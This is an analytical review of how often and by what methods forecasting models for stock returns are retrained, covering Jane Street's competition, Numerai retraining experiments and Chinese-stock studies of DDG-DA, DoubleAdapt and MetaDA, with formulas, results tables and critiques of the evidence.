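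Entries were ranked by a weighted R²:

R² = 1 − [sum of w × (y − forecast)²] / [sum of w × y²].

This is the out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero, except that rows with a larger weight w count for more.

Entries closed on 13 January 2025, and the final ranking used market data from the next six months. No entrant could have tuned a model or a retraining rule to those data, so the final test is less exposed to overfitting than a backtest.

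At the start of each day, every entry received the previous day's values of all nine responses, according to *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting* (2024), a set of HKUST course slides. An entry could train on these values or use them as inputs. Like public solutions from the competition, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) uses past responses as inputs, including responses from earlier in the test period. A model with such inputs can respond to some market changes even if its parameters never change.

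The final scores were tiny. The site clist.by, which copies contest results, lists a score of 0.01 for both seventh and 847th place. These scores are rounded, so the true scores lay between 0.005 and 0.015. An R² of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between forecasts and outcomes if the forecasts are scaled correctly.

### What daily updates added

Evgeniia Volkova entered a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and made a small incremental update to it after each day. The updates raised validation R² by 0.008. *What actually matters in Jane Street's prediction problems* (2026), a compilation of entrants' write-ups, lists the gains from each part of Volkova's entry.

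| Change | Gain in validation R² |
|---|---|
| Daily updates | 0.0080 |
| Market averages, past responses and rolling statistics as inputs | About 0.0030 |
| Training on several responses at once | About 0.0020 |
| Averaging six models | 0.0007 |

If the gain from daily updates carried over fully to the final test, it would be 0.5 to 1.6 times a final score in the range above. But the four gains add up to 0.0137, which would mean the basic network contributed almost nothing to the score. Either the validation scores were higher than the final ones or the gains overlap.

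The compilation calls these figures the "winner's ledger", although Volkova was sixth on the public leaderboard, which used only data from before the deadline. The final scores can't confirm the gain, because each measures a complete entry and entries differed in many ways. A direct test would have been to enter the same network twice, with and without daily updates.

Volkova also wrote that "one-day updates for almost a year is enough". If this holds for other networks, daily updates could let their owners wait about a year between full retrains.

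Some of the gain may have come from correcting the size of the forecasts, without learning any new relationship. If forecasts are c times their ideal size, the score is

R² = (best possible R²) × (2c − c²).

Suppose a frozen network could score 0.010 with forecasts of the right size, but its forecasts are now 1.9 times too large. Its score is then only 0.002. Updates that only shrank the forecasts would raise the score by 0.008, the same gain that Volkova reported. An owner can check for this by rescaling the frozen network's forecasts with the same regression that tests them for decay. If the updated network still scores higher than the rescaled one, the updates have done more than correct the size of the forecasts.

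### The size of each update

Entrants who updated a network daily had to choose several settings, including the learning rate, whether to replay the last seven days, whether to reset the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes) each day, and how much the past should influence the optimiser's updates. A simple linear model shows why these settings can determine whether updates help.

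Suppose the model has 79 uncorrelated inputs, that the inputs and the target all have a variance of 1, and that each day brings 1,000 independent examples. Every morning, the update moves each coefficient part of the way towards the value that would have fitted yesterday best:

new coefficient = old coefficient + η × (yesterday's best value − old coefficient).

Here η is the learning rate. If the true coefficients change, a share (1 − η)^t of the gap remains after t days. A higher rate closes the gap faster, but it also lets more of each day's noise into the coefficients. In a stable market, that noise lowers R² by about

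(79/1,000) × η/(2 − η).

| Learning rate η | Trading days to close half the gap | R² lost to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.0020 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.0088 |

If the best possible R² is 0.01, a rate of 0.20 loses almost all of it, while a rate of 0.01 loses very little but takes more than three months to close half the gap after a change. These rates can't be applied directly to a neural network, which has many more parameters and usually a more complicated optimiser, but the same tradeoff exists there.

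Replaying recent days can either steady the updates or make them noisier. If the model takes one step each morning, based on the average of the last seven days, the loss from noise at a learning rate of 0.05 falls slightly, from 0.0020 to 0.0018. If it takes seven steps, one for each of those days, it moves about 30% of the way towards the past week's values every morning, and the loss rises to about 0.007. An owner who replays days this way should therefore lower the learning rate.

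The optimiser's memory also affects the size of the steps. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error). It also keeps a running average of the squared gradient. Each step is roughly

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

On the first step of a fresh optimiser, both averages contain only the new day's gradient, so the gradient's size cancels out. Every parameter moves by the full learning rate, even if the new day's data contain almost no evidence about it. This happens every day if the optimiser is reset daily and takes only one step a day.

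Keeping the old optimiser avoids this but makes the steps larger just when the data are noisiest. At its usual setting, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, which is four years at one step per trading day. If the typical forecast error doubles, the gradients roughly double too, but the average in the denominator of Adam's update barely changes at first. Averaging over 100 steps instead lets the denominator adjust within a few months.

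One entrant refitted a LightGBM model (a set of boosted decision trees) every 20 days and updated a neural network daily, but neither improved the results. The LightGBM result is easier to explain. If the training data cover 1,000 days, adding 20 more gives the newest days only 2% of the weight in the fit, whereas daily updates at a rate of 0.01 in the linear example would give them 18%. Refitting on such a long history is therefore a weak test of whether adapting to recent data helps.

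The network result conflicts more directly with Volkova's. The two networks may have needed different update settings, or one may already have adapted through its inputs. The effect of incremental updates also varied by model in the exchange-rate comparison, where they improved DLinear but usually made iTransformer worse. A model's owner should therefore test daily updates on the network they plan to use and compare the results with those of a frozen copy.

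### Numerai's weekly rankings

Numerai gives participants free stock data and uses their rankings of stocks to build a portfolio. *Online learning techniques for prediction of temporal tabular datasets with regime changes* (Wong and Barahona, 2023) uses a version of the data that starts in January 2003 and has 1,181 inputs for each stock, updated weekly and sorted into five bins. The main target is the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, after a proprietary adjustment. Numerai scores each week's submission by the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, a form of the information coefficient.

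Numerai participants don't know which stocks they are ranking and can't follow one stock from week to week, so a recurrent network can't learn from a stock's recent history. Jane Street's data identified each instrument, so a network like Volkova's could follow each one's anonymised inputs over time.

A refit of a 20-day forecast model can't use the latest four weeks of data. For Numerai's 60-day targets, the delay is about 12 weeks. Each weekly retraining adds one week of examples that are already at least a month old.

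Live performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the market. kenfus (2025), in *Numerai*, describes models from a top-ten participant that had excellent cross-validation scores but inconsistent live results. By comparing the backtest with live results round by round, kenfus found that a subtle bug in data preparation was the cause. Retraining would not have fixed the bug, so it is worth making this comparison before blaming concept shift.

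### Twelve frozen models against a weekly refit

Another participant tested retraining directly in the forum post *When to Retrain a Model*. They retrained one model every Saturday and, for 12 weeks from January 2025, also saved a copy of each new version and left it unchanged. All the copies made live predictions alongside the model that was still being retrained.

The post gives most events by round number. The dates below assume five rounds a week, which matches the dates it does give.

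| Approximate date | Round | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 924 | First copy frozen |
| Early April | 979 | Twelfth copy frozen |
| Early June | 1024 | Weekly model pulls ahead |
| Late July | 1059 | Weekly model falls behind the frozen copies |
| Late August | 1079 | Frozen copies stop earning positive returns |
| Early December | 1154 | Frozen copies begin a final decline |
| Late December | 1164 | Weekly model switches to a new version of the dataset |

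The participant concludes that weekly retraining is probably unnecessary but monthly retraining seems to be the minimum. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The 12 frozen copies made highly correlated predictions, so a few more weeks of training data changed the model very little. But no model was retrained monthly, or every two or three months.

The timing of the split also suggests that models don't become outdated at a fixed age. When the weekly model pulled ahead in June, the oldest frozen copy was about 20 weeks old and the newest only nine. If age alone determined when a copy fell behind, the oldest should have done so about 11 weeks before the newest. Instead, the post describes the weekly model pulling ahead of the frozen copies as a group. Something in the market or in the newer training data probably mattered more than the copies' exact age.

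The turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025 may explain why frozen copies of such different ages fell behind together. Because of the four-week delay, the newest frozen copy had no outcomes from that month, while the weekly model would have had some by June. This is only a guess, but if it is right, a refit in late May or early June could have captured most of the benefit, whatever the schedule before then.

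The 12 copies were similar, which makes it less likely that the weekly model's lead came only from a lucky random seed. If retraining changed the model a lot by chance, the copies would have differed from one another. But because they mostly had the same good and bad weeks, the 12 copies provide little more evidence than a single frozen model.

The experiment also covers only one year, with about 11 separate 20-day periods from January to early December. The weekly model trailed the frozen copies for roughly one of those periods. It was second on Numerai's leaderboard when the participant wrote the post. A model near the top of a large leaderboard has usually had some luck as well as skill, and that luck would make it look better than it should against its own frozen copies.

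The participant attributes the frozen copies' decline mainly to a score called meta model contribution (MMC), which measures what a model adds to the combined predictions of Numerai's participants. A frozen model's MMC can therefore fall when other participants learn the same patterns, even if its predictions are as accurate as before. This is a good reason for Numerai participants to retrain, since their rewards can depend on making predictions that differ from those of others. For an owner who trades on a single model's forecasts, the correlation with returns matters more than MMC.

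The last part of the experiment is the hardest to interpret. The frozen copies used version 5.0 of Numerai's dataset, and the participant suspects that the introduction of version 5.2 caused their final decline. The weekly model switched to version 5.2 about two weeks after that decline began, so from then on it differed from the frozen copies in its inputs as well as in the age of its parameters.

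A better experiment would freeze new copies of the model throughout the year, add models refitted monthly and quarterly, use the same dataset for every model, and repeat the comparison with several types of model. The post is useful evidence that a frozen stock-ranking model can fall behind within months, but "monthly" is a reasonable guess at how often to retrain rather than a measured limit.

### Adapting the predictions instead

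To handle Numerai's changing data, Wong and Barahona test two ways to adjust a model's predictions after training, because retraining takes a lot of computation and a new fit can behave differently from the old one. Their underlying models are boosted decision trees, which did better than neural networks on this data. According to *What actually matters in Jane Street's prediction problems*, neural networks won both of Jane Street's Kaggle competitions. The choice of model affects how easy it is to update, because a few gradient steps can adjust a network's parameters, whereas boosted trees usually need new trees or a full refit.

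One of their methods, dynamic feature projection, reduces the linear correlation between the predictions and a changing subset of the inputs. In its simplest form, with one centred input f and predictions p, the adjusted prediction for each stock is

p − b × f, where b = (sum of f × p) / (sum of f²).

Suppose four stocks have inputs of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the model's predictions for them are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Then b = 2, and the adjusted predictions are −1, 1, −1 and 1. The predictions are no longer higher on average for stocks with a high input, but they still rank stocks with the same input in the original order.

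| Realised returns | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Old relationship holds: −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Effect of the input reverses: 1, 3, −3, −1 | −0.60 | 0.45 |

The adjustment protects the predictions if the input's effect reverses, but makes them much less accurate if it doesn't. Wong and Barahona report that the method reduced drawdown (the fall from a previous peak) during regime changes. It protects only against concept shift in the chosen subset of inputs, and it doesn't help the model learn a new relationship.

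Their other method combines several trained models and changes the selection over time, favouring those that have done well recently. It improved the Sharpe ratio and the Calmar ratio, which divides the yearly return by the largest drawdown. The models' parameters stay fixed, so changing the selection takes almost no computation.

This result seems to conflict with the test on US industry portfolios, where judging models on only the last 32 months gave half the R² of judging them on all history. Combining several models may explain some of the difference, because one poor choice does less damage than when relying on a single model. The studies also use different data and measures. On Numerai's main target, "recent" performance is always at least four weeks old, so the method can still favour a model whose good period has just ended.

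Wong and Barahona average each method's predictions over ten random seeds to reduce the role of luck, and they leave a gap between training and test periods. These precautions make their comparison more reliable than one participant's live record. But both methods can only reweight or adjust what the models have already learned, so the models still need an occasional refit to pick up relationships absent from the old training data.

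## Chinese stocks: full retraining against incremental updates

A model can be refit through full retraining or incremental updates. For daily stock returns, the closest comparisons of the two come from studies on Chinese shares. These studies all use a fixed update schedule, so their results bear more on how to update a model than on when.

### The shared setting

Most of these studies use mainland Chinese stocks from the CSI 300 (the 300 largest companies) and the CSI 500 (the next 500). The model predicts each stock's next-day return from its trading volume and five prices (open, close, high, low and volume-weighted average) on each of the past 60 days, 360 numbers in all. Every r trading days, usually 15 or 20, the researchers update the model and use it to forecast the next r days.

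The researchers usually train on data from 2008–2014, validate on 2015–2016 and test on January 2017 to July 2020, or about 870 trading days. They score each method by its average daily information coefficient and by the excess return of a simulated portfolio of top-ranked stocks over an index. Much of the code builds on Qlib, Microsoft's open-source investment platform.

### DDG-DA: reweighting history before a full refit

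Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, start from plain full retraining, which fits a new model every 20 trading days to the latest two years of data and counts every observation equally. DDG-DA keeps the schedule and the window but gives more weight to the parts of history that should resemble the coming month. A separate weighting model sets the weights, using measures of how similar each stretch of history is to a series of recent periods. It learns as follows:

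1. For a past date, assign weights to the two years of data before it.
2. Fit a linear regression to the weighted data. With inputs X, returns y and the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Q, its coefficients are
φ = (X′QX)⁻¹ × X′Qy.
3. Measure the regression's squared error on the month that followed.
4. Adjust the weighting model to reduce this error across all the months from 2011 to 2015.

The linear regression only stands in for the real forecasting model. Because a formula gives its coefficients, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the next month's error. In live use, the owner fits the real model from scratch with the same weights.

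Suppose a model has one input, whose slope was 0.5 in half of the past months and −0.1 in the other half. Equal weights give a slope of 0.2. Weighting the months with the higher slope five times as heavily gives 0.4, which is better if the coming month will resemble them. But no set of weights can give a slope above 0.5, so the method can't prepare the model for a relationship that is absent from the two-year window.

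Li and colleagues tested DDG-DA on about 4,000 Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2020. The table compares it with equal weights and with weights that fade exponentially as data age. The Sharpe ratios are yearly and use returns in excess of the CSI 500 index.

| Forecasting model | Information coefficient, equal weights | Fading weights | DDG-DA | Sharpe, equal weights | Sharpe, DDG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
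| Linear | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Simple feedforward network | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.131 | 1.51 | 2.41 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| LSTM | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| GRU | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 1.65 | 1.70 |

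DDG-DA had the highest information coefficient with every model, but its lead over fading weights almost disappeared with the GRU and the LSTM with attention. Fading weights need no second model, so they are worth trying first with a recurrent network. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.90 with LightGBM but by an average of only 0.19 with the other six models, a gain that could easily be due to chance in a five-year test.

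DDG-DA also depends on shifts following a pattern. Li and colleagues built four artificial datasets in which the relationship changed abruptly and at random, and the method did not perform consistently well on them.

### DoubleAdapt: learning how to update

A plain incremental update adjusts the current parameters to fit the last r days better, but the model's user needs good forecasts for the next r days. *DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) therefore trains the update itself, learning a starting point φ for the forecasting model's parameters and a data transformation with parameters ψ so that one short update improves forecasts in the following period.

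This takes two levels of optimisation. The lower level is a single update on the transformed data from period k, with learning rate η:

θₖ = φ − η × (gradient of the error on transformed period k, at φ).

The upper level chooses φ and ψ to minimise

sum over k of [error of θₖ on period k + 1].

For example, suppose an update moves a coefficient 30% of the way towards the value that best fits the latest period. That value is 2.0, and the best value for the next period is 1.6. Starting from 1.9, the update gives 1.93, which is too high, while starting from 1.43 gives 1.60. The upper level would therefore lower the starting point if other past periods showed the same pattern.

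The transformation adjusts both inputs and returns. It adds a weighted mix of several linear transformations to each stock's inputs, and the weights depend on those inputs, so different kinds of stock receive different adjustments. It also rescales and shifts the past returns used for the update, then applies the inverse to the model's forecasts. A penalty keeps the adjusted returns close to the real ones. After each period, the method also uses the new returns to improve φ and ψ.

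On the shared data, each input transformation has only 42 adjustable parameters, because it applies the same ones to each of the 60 days. According to the notes to the method's code, *DoubleAdapt (KDD'23)*, richer inputs need a carefully designed transformation to avoid overfitting. With a 20-day interval, seven years of training data give the upper level only about 85 pairs of consecutive periods to learn from.

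### MetaDA: adding a similar past period

The latest r days may give a poor guide to the next r if the market is about to return to an older pattern. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning of Stock Trends via Meta-Learning with Dynamic Adaptation*, propose MetaDA for this case. It keeps the two-level update and the data transformation, and can add one past period to the data for each update:

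1. Summarise each past period as a list of numbers, by averaging the forecasting network's internal representations of the stocks.
2. Feed the latest summaries to a small recurrent network that predicts the next period's summary.
3. Find the past period whose summary is closest to the prediction.
4. If the prediction passes a check on its reliability, update the model on that period together with the latest one. Otherwise, use only the latest.

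Like DDG-DA, MetaDA can only reuse patterns that have occurred before, but it can search much further back because it keeps a summary of every past period instead of a two-year window.

### Reweighted refits against short updates

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the shared data with a 15-day interval and averaged five runs of each. The table gives information coefficients. The "recent only" column shows MetaDA without the added history.

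| Stocks and network | DDG-DA | Plain incremental | DoubleAdapt | MetaDA, recent only | MetaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300, LSTM | 0.0452 | 0.0484 | 0.0520 | 0.0517 | 0.0525 |
| CSI 300, GRU | 0.0532 | 0.0536 | 0.0570 | 0.0573 | 0.0584 |
| CSI 300, transformer | 0.0161 | 0.0333 | 0.0359 | 0.0406 | 0.0430 |
| CSI 500, LSTM | 0.0530 | 0.0529 | 0.0554 | 0.0576 | 0.0577 |
| CSI 500, GRU | 0.0508 | 0.0554 | 0.0584 | 0.0597 | 0.0606 |
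| CSI 500, transformer | 0.0119 | 0.0395 | 0.0490 | 0.0524 | 0.0552 |

With the LSTM and the GRU, plain incremental updates beat DDG-DA's full refits by only 0.002 on average. The gap was far larger with the transformer. Drift probably doesn't explain the larger gap, since all three networks were forecasting the same market. Training a transformer from scratch on noisy returns may work badly, in which case each full refit repeats the problem.

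DoubleAdapt beat plain incremental updates in all six rows. C-MAML, a simpler method that learns only the starting point, beat them in three. Much of DoubleAdapt's gain therefore probably came from transforming the data.

By contrast, the added history in MetaDA contributed little. MetaDA's average lead over DoubleAdapt was 0.0033, but the version without history led by 0.0019. That version works much like DoubleAdapt, so more than half of MetaDA's lead came from differences in implementation or tuning. Huang and colleagues show one 15-day period in which the added history raised the information coefficient from 0.043 to 0.066, but this is weak evidence because the coefficient varies so much from day to day.

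### Full refits that leave out the newest data

Huang and colleagues point out a disadvantage of full retraining as it is usually done. The model never trains on the newest data, because researchers reserve them for validation to decide when to stop training. With the shared split, a full refit at the start of 2017 would train on data up to 2014, while an incremental model would already have trained on 2015 and 2016 as well. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's yearly refits on US stocks also left a gap, of 12 years.

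The comparison between DDG-DA and incremental updates therefore mixes two effects, the starting point of the fit and the age of the newest training data. A model's owner can remove the second effect by using the validation data to choose the number of training passes, then refitting on all the data for that many passes. The owner could also follow each full refit with one incremental update on the validation data. Huang and colleagues tested neither option, nor did they test plain full retraining with equal weights. Their results are good evidence that incremental updates can match reweighted refits on these stocks, but they can't show that starting from the old parameters is better when both methods train on equally recent data.

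### Run time and the update interval

Incremental updates took far less computation. These are Huang and colleagues' total times for all the updates in the CSI 300 test, in seconds.

| Method | LSTM | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDG-DA | 4,974 | 4,983 | 3,732 |
| Plain incremental | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| DoubleAdapt | 2.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| MetaDA | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8.2 |

Most of DDG-DA's time goes into the refits. In Li and colleagues' own test, plain full retraining took 185 minutes and DDG-DA took 217. The longest time in the table, 83 minutes over three and a half years, is about a minute and a half per refit, which hardly matters for a fund with one small network. The saving becomes important with large networks, many models, or research that repeats the whole simulation.

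According to the *DoubleAdapt (KDD'23)* notes, the experiments used a 20-day interval because full retraining and DDG-DA took too long with a five-day interval, at about three days for ten runs. The notes also say that DoubleAdapt can perform better with the shorter interval, so the published comparison may understate what frequent incremental updates can do.

Li and colleagues likewise found that shorter intervals helped DDG-DA, with diminishing gains. They suggest plotting performance against the interval on validation data and choosing the point where the curve flattens. The forecast horizon limits how short the interval can be for DoubleAdapt, because the newest outcomes are still unknown at each update. Its notes recommend an interval at least three or four days longer than the horizon, which allows weekly updates for a one-day forecast but means waiting more than a month between updates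 for a 20-day forecast.

*QuantBench* (2025) compared longer refitting intervals on US stocks from 2021 to 2023. Refitting every three months did better than refitting every six or 12 months, and never refitting did worst. This is one of the few direct tests of refit frequency on daily stock data, but its three years cover only one sequence of market conditions, and the models refitted more often also trained on more data.

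### Seeds, tuning and trading costs

The differences between the incremental methods are small compared with the noise. In Huang and colleagues' test with the GRU on the CSI 300, DoubleAdapt's daily information coefficient had a standard deviation of about 0.136, so its average over 870 days has a standard error of 0.0046. If two methods' daily coefficients have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.0015. DoubleAdapt's lead of 0.0034 over plain updates would then be more than two standard errors, and MetaDA's lead of 0.0014 over DoubleAdapt would be about one.

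Huang and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which compares the methods' average ranks across networks, stock sets and six performance measures. MetaDA ranked best, and its lead over several methods, including DDG-DA, was significant at the 10% level. But the six measures describe the same forecasts over the same dates, so they are far from independent evidence.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. With the GRU on the CSI 300, DoubleAdapt's information coefficient was 0.0687 in Zhao and colleagues' original paper and 0.0570 in Huang and colleagues' rerun on the same test dates. That gap is more than three times DoubleAdapt's lead over plain updates. The update intervals differed, and the learning rates may have too. The code notes strongly recommend tuning the rates separately for live updates, giving an example that lowers the rate for the data transformation from 0.01 to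 0.0001. Huang and colleagues report a single rate of 0.01.

The shared test period also introduces hindsight bias, a common problem in backtests, because anyone designing a new method in 2024 already knew which ideas had worked in that period.

The simulated returns are even less reliable than the information coefficients. With the GRU on the CSI 300, DDG-DA and plain incremental updates had almost equal coefficients (0.0532 and 0.0536) but yearly excess returns of 9.6% and 16.4%. Li and colleagues deducted 0.2% for trading costs, whereas Huang and colleagues state no cost. If a portfolio replaces five of its 50 stocks every day and pays 0.2% on each sale and each purchase, trading would cost about 10% a year, which would remove most of the excess return of any method in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

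### Later tests and successors

*CAST* (Peng, Khushi and Poon, 2026) compares its own trading system with DDG-DA and DoubleAdapt on four baskets of 30 stocks from 2010 to 2025. DoubleAdapt's yearly Sharpe ratio ranged from −0.54 to 0.03 before costs. DDG-DA's was between 0.44 and 0.52 in three baskets and −0.50 in the Tokyo basket. The ratio for Enhancer, a later method that also adapts to changing relationships between stocks, ranged from −0.37 to 0.14.

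The test that produced these poor results was probably unfair to all three methods. Peng and colleagues trained every baseline only on data from before 2010. In Tokyo, DDG-DA's price-forecast error had grown at least eightfold by the last three years, which would be surprising for a model refitted every month on recent data. The test therefore looks more like a measure of frozen models than a replication of the updating methods.

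*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) addresses a weakness of incremental updates. The newest examples with known outcomes may already be out of date. Its method, Proceed, estimates how far the data have shifted between those examples and the current inputs, then adjusts the model's parameters before forecasting. Proceed outperformed earlier online methods on five general forecasting datasets. It might help more with 20-day returns than with next-day returns, because the wait for outcomes is about a month rather than a day.

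*Adaptive Incremental Learning for Stock Trend Forecasting* (Delikaya, 2024) came closest to adding a trigger. The thesis's model compares the main directions of variation in the inputs across two consecutive windows. When they change, it adds layers to a GRU or switches layers on and off. On the CSI 300, it did slightly worse than DoubleAdapt, which updates on a schedule. Like the input tests on loans, this detector can miss a pure concept shift.
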